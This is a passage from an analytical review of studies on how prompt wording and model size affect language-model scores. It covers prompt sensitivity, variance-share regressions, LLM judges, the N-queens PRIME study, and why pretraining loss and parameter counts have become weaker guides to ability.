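GPT-4o was the most accurate of the five models and had the highest prompt share. Zhuo and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B tended to fail hard problems under every prompt, while GPT-4o often solved them under some prompts and not others. A more capable model can therefore be more sensitive because more of the hard problems are within its reach. (In Brittlebench, the two commercial models had lower prompt shares than most of the open ones, but their developers have not disclosed their sizes.)

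Whether to adjust for accuracy depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants fewer wrong answers when prompts are reworded benefits from a more accurate model. A researcher who wants to know whether size itself makes a model less sensitive to wording has to adjust for accuracy.

Low scores also leave little room for variation, and the average grades in Cao and colleagues' tests were well below 50 out of 100. A model's scores can vary more as they rise towards the middle of the scale, which may explain part of the increase in variation from Llama 2 7B to 70B.

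#### A "scaling law" that compares instructions

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, report what they call a scaling law, in which higher average performance goes with less variation between prompts. They compared 12,000 instructions, but a single model, Qwen-Plus, wrote all the replies, so the result does not show whether larger models are less sensitive to prompts.

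They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write ten new versions of each instruction. The five methods were paraphrasing, changing the style, adding irrelevant background, making the request vaguer and adding typing errors. An LLM judge, Grok 4 Fast, scored every reply from 1 to 100. For each instruction, the researchers calculated the average score $y$ and the standard deviation $x$ over the 11 versions, then fitted a line:

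$$y = 93.60 - 1.083x$$

The standard deviation accounts for 70 percent of the differences in average score between instructions. Xie and colleagues conclude that some features of an instruction's wording, such as technical terms and explicit directions, improve both performance and robustness.

A ceiling on the scores could produce almost the same line. Imagine that every instruction scores 93.6 under five of its versions and loses $d$ points under the other six, with $d$ varying from one instruction to another. The average score is then

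$$y = 93.6 - \frac{6d}{11}$$

and the standard deviation is

$$x = \frac{\sqrt{30}}{11}\,d$$

Combining the two gives

$$y = 93.6 - 1.095x$$

The slope is very close to the published one. In this imaginary case, the same lost points lower the average and raise the standard deviation, so the relationship doesn't explain why some instructions lose more points than others. Six is also a plausible number, because if each method produced two versions, six of the 11 contained irrelevant background, vague wording or typing errors, which could make a request harder to answer well.

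This calculation shows that the line alone is weak evidence for a shared linguistic cause. It doesn't prove that a ceiling caused the result, since real scores are less regular.

Xie and colleagues also rewrote instructions to include technical terms and explicit directions. This reduced the variation in scores on coding tasks by 40.7 percent without lowering the average, which is better evidence that wording matters. But a more detailed instruction can change the task, for example by specifying a format that the original left open. Neither result shows whether a larger model would be less sensitive to wording.

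### Comparisons that hold other things equal

An ideal test would compare models from the same family that differ in size but not in training or accuracy. As the table shows, none of the studies above fully does this. Developers rarely publish enough detail to show that they trained two sizes the same way, so "similar" training here means only that both models are the same kind of release from the same series.

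| Comparison | Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and 70B on HumanEval | Similar | 55% and 71% | Slightly lower after adjusting for accuracy |
| Series in the interaction study | Similar | Not matched | Lower |
| Sadrieh's Llama and Qwen3 pairs | Different | Not matched | Lower on individual items |
| OLMo 1B and 7B on MMLU | Similar | Not matched | Higher |
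| Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 32B | Similar | 77% and 81% | Much lower |
| Gemma 3 4B and 27B | Similar | 34% and 45% | Somewhat higher |

The Qwen2.5-VL pair comes closest to an ideal comparison because its two models differ by only 3 points in average accuracy. A ceiling effect therefore cannot explain why the spread fell by 70 percent.

Converting the lowest and highest scores to log-odds makes the image models easier to compare, because a given change in log-odds produces a smaller change in accuracy near 0 or 100 percent. On this scale, the spread fell from 0.52 to 0.17 for Qwen2.5-VL but rose from 0.18 to 0.24 for Gemma 3 and from 0.17 to 0.20 for GPT-5.2. The direction of the change therefore still differs among the three pairs after allowing for accuracy.

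The interaction study is the best evidence that sensitivity generally declines with scale, because it found a decline in many model series. But it did not match the models on accuracy, and IPS measures changes inside the model rather than changes in its answers. Within a family, a larger model is probably somewhat less sensitive on average, but exceptions are common enough that evaluators should measure sensitivity for each model.

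A stronger test would use models of several sizes trained on the same data with the same method. Researchers could then compare the models' prompt shares on sets of items chosen so that every model has about the same average accuracy. If they also recorded the gaps between answers, they could tell whether any remaining benefit of size comes from wider gaps or weaker disturbances.

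## Whether model size predicts scores better than prompt choice

Model size can predict scores well even if larger models are just as sensitive to prompts as smaller ones. Suppose a small model scores between 40 and 50 percent depending on the prompt, and a larger one scores between 70 and 80. Both ranges span 10 points, so the models are equally sensitive. But someone who knows which model was tested can predict its score to within 5 points, while the prompt alone doesn't reveal whether the score is nearer 45 or 75.

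In the image tests, Qwen2.5-VL 32B was much less sensitive to prompt format than the 7B version, but their average scores were close, so the 7B version still scored higher under some formats.

Most of the evidence compares individual models without isolating the effect of size. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ in their training data, fine-tuning and default settings, all of which affect scores. If a study attributes 90 percent of the variation to the choice of model, size could account for anywhere from none to nearly all of that share.

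### A regression on size and prompt

A regression, which is a formula that predicts a score from measured quantities, can separate size from the other differences between models. Let $s_{mj}$ be the score of model $m$ under prompt $j$, and let $x_m$ be the base-2 logarithm of the model's parameter count, minus the average for all the models. Then

$$s_{mj} = \mu + \beta x_m + u_m + \rho_j + \gamma_j x_m + \epsilon_{mj}$$

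The logarithm makes each doubling of size count as one step. The average gain from a doubling is $\beta$, and $u_m$ is how far model $m$ scores above or below what its size predicts. The average effect of prompt $j$ is $\rho_j$, and the interaction $\gamma_j$ is positive if larger models benefit from that prompt more than smaller ones do. The error term $\epsilon_{mj}$ covers chance and everything else. A study that compares named models measures $\beta x_m + u_m$ as a single quantity.

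"Size predicts scores more strongly than prompts do" usually means that size explains more of the variance in scores. If every model size is tested with every prompt, size's share of the variance is $\beta^2\,\text{Var}(x)/\text{Var}(s)$, and the share from prompts' average effects is $\text{Var}(\rho)/\text{Var}(s)$.

The claim could also be about how much larger a model must be to match the gain from a better prompt. If doubling the parameter count adds 2 points and a better prompt adds 4, the better prompt adds as much as two doublings, or four times as many parameters. This figure is often more useful to a developer choosing between paying for a larger model and spending time on the prompt.

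Model size can predict scores in new cases better than prompt choice does, even where the choice of prompt has large effects. With an estimate of $\beta$, a researcher can predict an untested model's score from its parameter count. A new prompt has no equivalent of a parameter count, so unless it resembles the tested ones, the best guess is that it will do about as well as the average prompt.

### How the choice of models and prompts changes the answer

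Suppose doubling a model's size adds 10 points to its score, and three prompts change the score by −3, 0 and +3 points. One researcher tests models with 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and another tests models with 28, 32 and 37 billion.

| | Wide range of sizes | Narrow range of sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores of the three models | 40, 60, 80 | 78, 80, 82 |
| Variance from size | 266.7 | 2.7 |
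| Variance from prompts | 6 | 6 |
| **Share from size** | **98%** | **31%** |

Size and prompts have the same effects in both tests. The better prompt raises the score by 3 points, as much as 0.3 of a doubling in model size, whichever models the researchers use. Yet the first researcher would conclude that size matters far more than prompts, and the second would conclude the opposite.

The range of prompts matters just as much. If the first researcher used prompts with effects of −30, 0 and +30 points, size's share would drop from 98 to 31 percent. Effects that large are more likely when the prompts differ in strategy, for instance when only some include an instruction to reason step by step.

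The share of score variance explained by model size or prompt choice depends on which models and prompts are tested. It can still be useful if those models and prompts resemble the options in a real decision, such as a company's shortlist of three models and the prompts its staff have written.

### Studies that compare models with prompts

#### Choosing between money now and later

The most lopsided result comes from *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026), which includes a test of patience in which a model chooses for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. The researchers varied the later sum and calculated the interest rate that best fitted the model's choices. A model that chooses to wait a month only if the later sum is at least $101 is choosing as if the rate were about 12 percent a year.

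To test robustness, Fish and colleagues ran six commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with 36 different names for the user. The choice of model explained 97.9 percent of the variance in the implied rate, while the name explained 0.31 percent, about what chance would produce with 36 names.

Adding a name is a very small change, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of paraphrases or formats. The interest rate also has no correct value, so the test measures a tendency, not an ability. In the main experiment, with four waiting times, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an implied rate of 11.3 percent, while the other five models ranged from 3.8 to 6.8 percent. Leaving out that model would remove most of the variance between models, but rates would still vary far more between models than between names.

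Model size may explain little of these differences. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored only 1.1 points apart, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 5.9 points above its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers have not disclosed the sizes of these models, so outside researchers cannot regress scores on size.

#### Uses for a plastic bottle

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They used ten prompts and collected 100 replies for each combination of model and prompt. Software rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5. The table shows where the variance came from.

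| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeating the same prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Prompt choice affected originality almost as much as model choice did, but it hardly affected the number of ideas. None of the prompts asked for a particular number, so the count mostly reflects how many ideas each model produces by default.

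The ten prompts mix rewording with changes of strategy. Four made minor changes to the basic prompt, such as synonyms or typing errors, and produced similar originality scores. The prompts that raised originality told the model to think across different fields, to avoid generic ideas, or to act as the most creative person on the planet. With only the minor changes, prompt choice would have accounted for a much smaller share of the variation in scores.

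The share of variation attributed to the model doesn't isolate the effect of size either. Haase and colleagues list the size of six of the 12 models only as "Large", and they ran every model with its provider's default settings, which also affect the results. Two of the models were versions of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters each, so size cannot explain why the version trained to reason before answering gave an average of 30 ideas and the other gave 48.

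The researchers suggest that smaller models such as Llama 3.3 70B gained little from the creative persona because they are less capable of role-play. But Gemma 3 27B, which has fewer than half as many parameters, had one of the largest gains. Its originality with the persona was 2.1 standard deviations above its own average, compared with 0.5 for Llama.

#### Grading research papers

*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) had six models grade 2,780 health and life science papers from their titles and abstracts. It used 58 prompts that differed in wording and in whether they listed the possible grades or allowed fractional grades. It measured success by the correlation between each model's grades and one human expert's. The table gives the results for five of the models.

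| Model | Lowest correlation | Average | Highest | Grades averaged over all 58 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Magistral Small | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The study concludes that the choice of model usually matters more than the choice of prompt, which is right for most of the models. GPT-4.1 mini did about as well with its worst prompt as Qwen3 did with its best. But Llama 4 Scout's correlation varied by 0.38 across prompts, more than the 0.32 gap between the best and worst models' averages.

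Qwen3, DeepSeek R1 and Magistral are similar in size, so the large gaps between them must come mainly from something else. One possible cause is the software that extracted the grades, which was different for each model.

The best prompts also differed between models. Prompts that worked well for Gemma 3 27B, the sixth model, tended to work badly for GPT-4.1 mini, with a correlation of −0.68 between the two models' results. A prompt's average effect can therefore be small even when the choice of prompt matters a lot for each model. In the regression, most of that variation would fall under $\epsilon_{mj}$, or under $\gamma_j$ if it varied with model size.

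Averaging a model's grades over all 58 prompts gave a higher correlation than its best single prompt did. It also moved Llama 4 Scout from fourth place to second. Part of the gain probably comes from averaging out random variation, since these models graded each paper only once per prompt.

#### Designing an LLM judge

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026) compared ten recent models as judges. The models rated sentences for sentiment and toxicity, and decided whether answers to very hard exam questions were correct. The researchers used three prompts, from a minimal instruction to a long one with examples and scoring principles. They also varied the rating scale for the sentences and the reasoning effort for the exam answers.

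The table shows how much the results changed on average when only one of these choices changed. Bias is the judge's average rating minus the human average, on a seven-point scale. Leniency is the share of the judge's mistakes in which it accepted a wrong answer.

| What changed | Sentiment bias | Toxicity bias | Accuracy on exam answers | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.08 | 0.15 | 1.2 points | 23.2 points |
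| Prompt | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.4 points | 18.1 points |
| Rating scale | 0.06 | 0.19 | – | – |
| Reasoning effort | – | – | 0.1 points | 2.3 points |

Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the model the dominant source of variance in both kinds of task. Their figures support this for the exam answers, especially the 47 most disputed ones, where changing the model altered accuracy by 12.7 points and changing the prompt altered it by 2.1. The evidence is weaker for the ratings. Averaged over sentiment and toxicity, changing the rating scale shifted the bias by 0.13, changing the model by 0.11 and changing the prompt by 0.10. However, the model had the most influence on whether a judge rated too high or too low.

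The judges were right on 96.5 percent of 600 answers, so a typical leniency figure is based on only about 21 mistakes and is less certain than it looks.

The best judge also varies with the prompt and scale. Across the 12 combinations, five different models came first for sentiment and six for toxicity. GLM-5.3 came first in four of the toxicity comparisons and ninth in two others.

### Studies that compare models by size

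#### Judging search results

*Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) comes closer to testing size. UMBRELA is a prompt that asks a model to grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3. Farzi and Dietz gave it to models of very different sizes and compared the grades with human ones. In the table, kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and the last column shows how closely a ranking of search systems based on the model's grades matched one based on human grades. All figures are for the 2023 dataset.

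| Model | Parameters | Kappa, four grades | Kappa, relevant or not | Agreement on ranking (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.8 billion | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | Not disclosed | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.91 |

Size predicts agreement on individual grades fairly well, but it is a poor predictor of how well a model ranks search systems. Llama 3 8B ranked them slightly better than GPT-4o. Errors on single passages largely cancel out when the grades are combined into a ranking. There were exceptions for individual grades too. In the 2019 and 2020 datasets, FLAN-T5-large separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones better than Llama 3 8B, although it is ten times smaller.

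Farzi and Dietz conclude that the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt, but they compared only two prompts, UMBRELA and a simpler one, on one model, Llama 3 8B. The two prompts did about equally well in most comparisons. But on the 2023 dataset, switching from the simpler prompt to UMBRELA raised kappa for binary relevance labels from 0.25 to 0.32, nearly as much as moving from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.3 70B. The prompts also differed in more than wording, since only UMBRELA included instructions to consider the searcher's intent and the passage's trustworthiness.

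#### PRIME

Few studies seem to both fit scores to parameter counts and vary the prompt. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did so in *PRIME*, using a chess puzzle that requires placing *N* queens on an *N* × *N* board so that none can attack another. They placed all but the last queen and asked for its column. They gave seven open models 200 such boards with each of two prompts.

The basic prompt only asked the model to place the final queen. The structured prompt stated the rules, told the model to check each possible column against every queen, specified the answer format and gave worked examples.

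| Model | Basic prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 24.3% | 83.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 30.5% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 28.2% | 85.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 38.8% | 92.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 45.2% | 94.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 57.8% | 96.4% |

The prompt accounts for about 91 percent of the variance in these 14 scores, the model for 7 percent, and their interaction for 1.5 percent. Every model scored higher with the structured prompt than the largest model did with the basic one.

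This result is strong evidence that a prompt can matter more than size, but the structured prompt changes the strategy as well as the wording, because it gives the model a procedure and examples to follow. Its format instructions may also have made more of the answers readable. The result therefore doesn't show that a paraphrase could affect scores more than a fifteenfold difference in size.

The puzzle is also easier than it looks, because a model can solve it without checking any diagonals. A valid solution has one queen in every column, so the last queen must go in the only empty column. A prompt that merely pointed this out might have worked as well as the structured one.

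Xu and colleagues report that each doubling of size added 7.8 points with the basic prompt and 3.1 with the structured prompt. Fitting a line to the scores in their table gives 8.8 and 3.2. By either estimate, the structured prompt reduced the percentage-point gain per doubling by more than half.

This reduction is a ceiling effect. The structured prompt brought the smallest model to 84 percent, which left the larger ones little room to do better. In log-odds, which allow for the ceiling, doubling model size added 0.38 with the basic prompt and 0.43 with the structured one. GPT-OSS 120B also made 44 percent fewer errors than Qwen3 8B with the basic prompt and 78 percent fewer with the structured one. Larger models kept their advantage, and the scores would probably have differed more on a harder version of the puzzle.

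The researchers also estimate that the structured prompt improved Gemma 3 12B's score as much as an 8.5-fold increase in size would have. Their table implies that the equivalent increase is larger, because GPT-OSS 120B is ten times as large as Gemma and scored only 57.8 percent with the basic prompt, while Gemma scored 88.2 percent with the structured one. No model in the test was large enough to show what size would be needed to match Gemma's score with the basic prompt.

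Whether model size predicts scores depends on how researchers count parameters. The correlation between log size and the basic-prompt scores is 0.97 for total parameters but about −0.5 for active parameters. The sign changes because the three most accurate models, the two GPT-OSS models and Qwen3-Coder, are mixtures of experts that use only about 3 to 5 billion parameters for each token. The negative correlation doesn't show that smaller models are better at the puzzle, because the seven models also differ in training, and seven is too few to separate the effects of size and training.

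### Why size has become a weaker guide to ability

Among models from the same family and generation, the larger one usually scores higher. Across generations, better training often matters more than size. In Brittlebench, for example, Qwen3 32B scored 15 points higher than the older Llama 3.3 70B on the original items.

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and its average error is called the loss. Larger models trained on more text usually have a lower loss. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to OpenAI's proposal that companies use loss to help pace AI development.

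The figures below, which the Japanese news site oaoage reproduces in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how much loss and ability can diverge. A higher capability index means a more capable model.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their index scores rise by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

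Two models with equal loss may have different numbers of parameters, but loss reflects most of what a model gains from being larger in pretraining. Differences in ability between models with equal loss must therefore come largely from something other than size. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train heavily with reinforcement learning.

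Training compute has also become a less reliable guide. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he added that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure and that many recent gains came from better algorithms.

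A regression can partly allow for these changes by giving each model family and generation its own baseline, $\mu_f$, in place of the single $\mu$. The estimate of $\beta$ then comes only from comparing models within the same family and generation, such as Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. This estimate measures the effect of size when training is similar, but the regression cannot predict the score of a model from a new family.

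Developers of the leading commercial models usually keep parameter counts secret, so researchers have to rely on estimates, which can be badly wrong. Farzi and Dietz used a leaked estimate for GPT-4 in place of a figure for GPT-4o, and they gave DeepSeek V3 about 145 billion parameters, although its developer had published the correct figure of 671 billion. Random errors in size tend to pull the estimate of $\beta$ towards zero, so a regression based on guessed sizes will usually make size look less important than it is.
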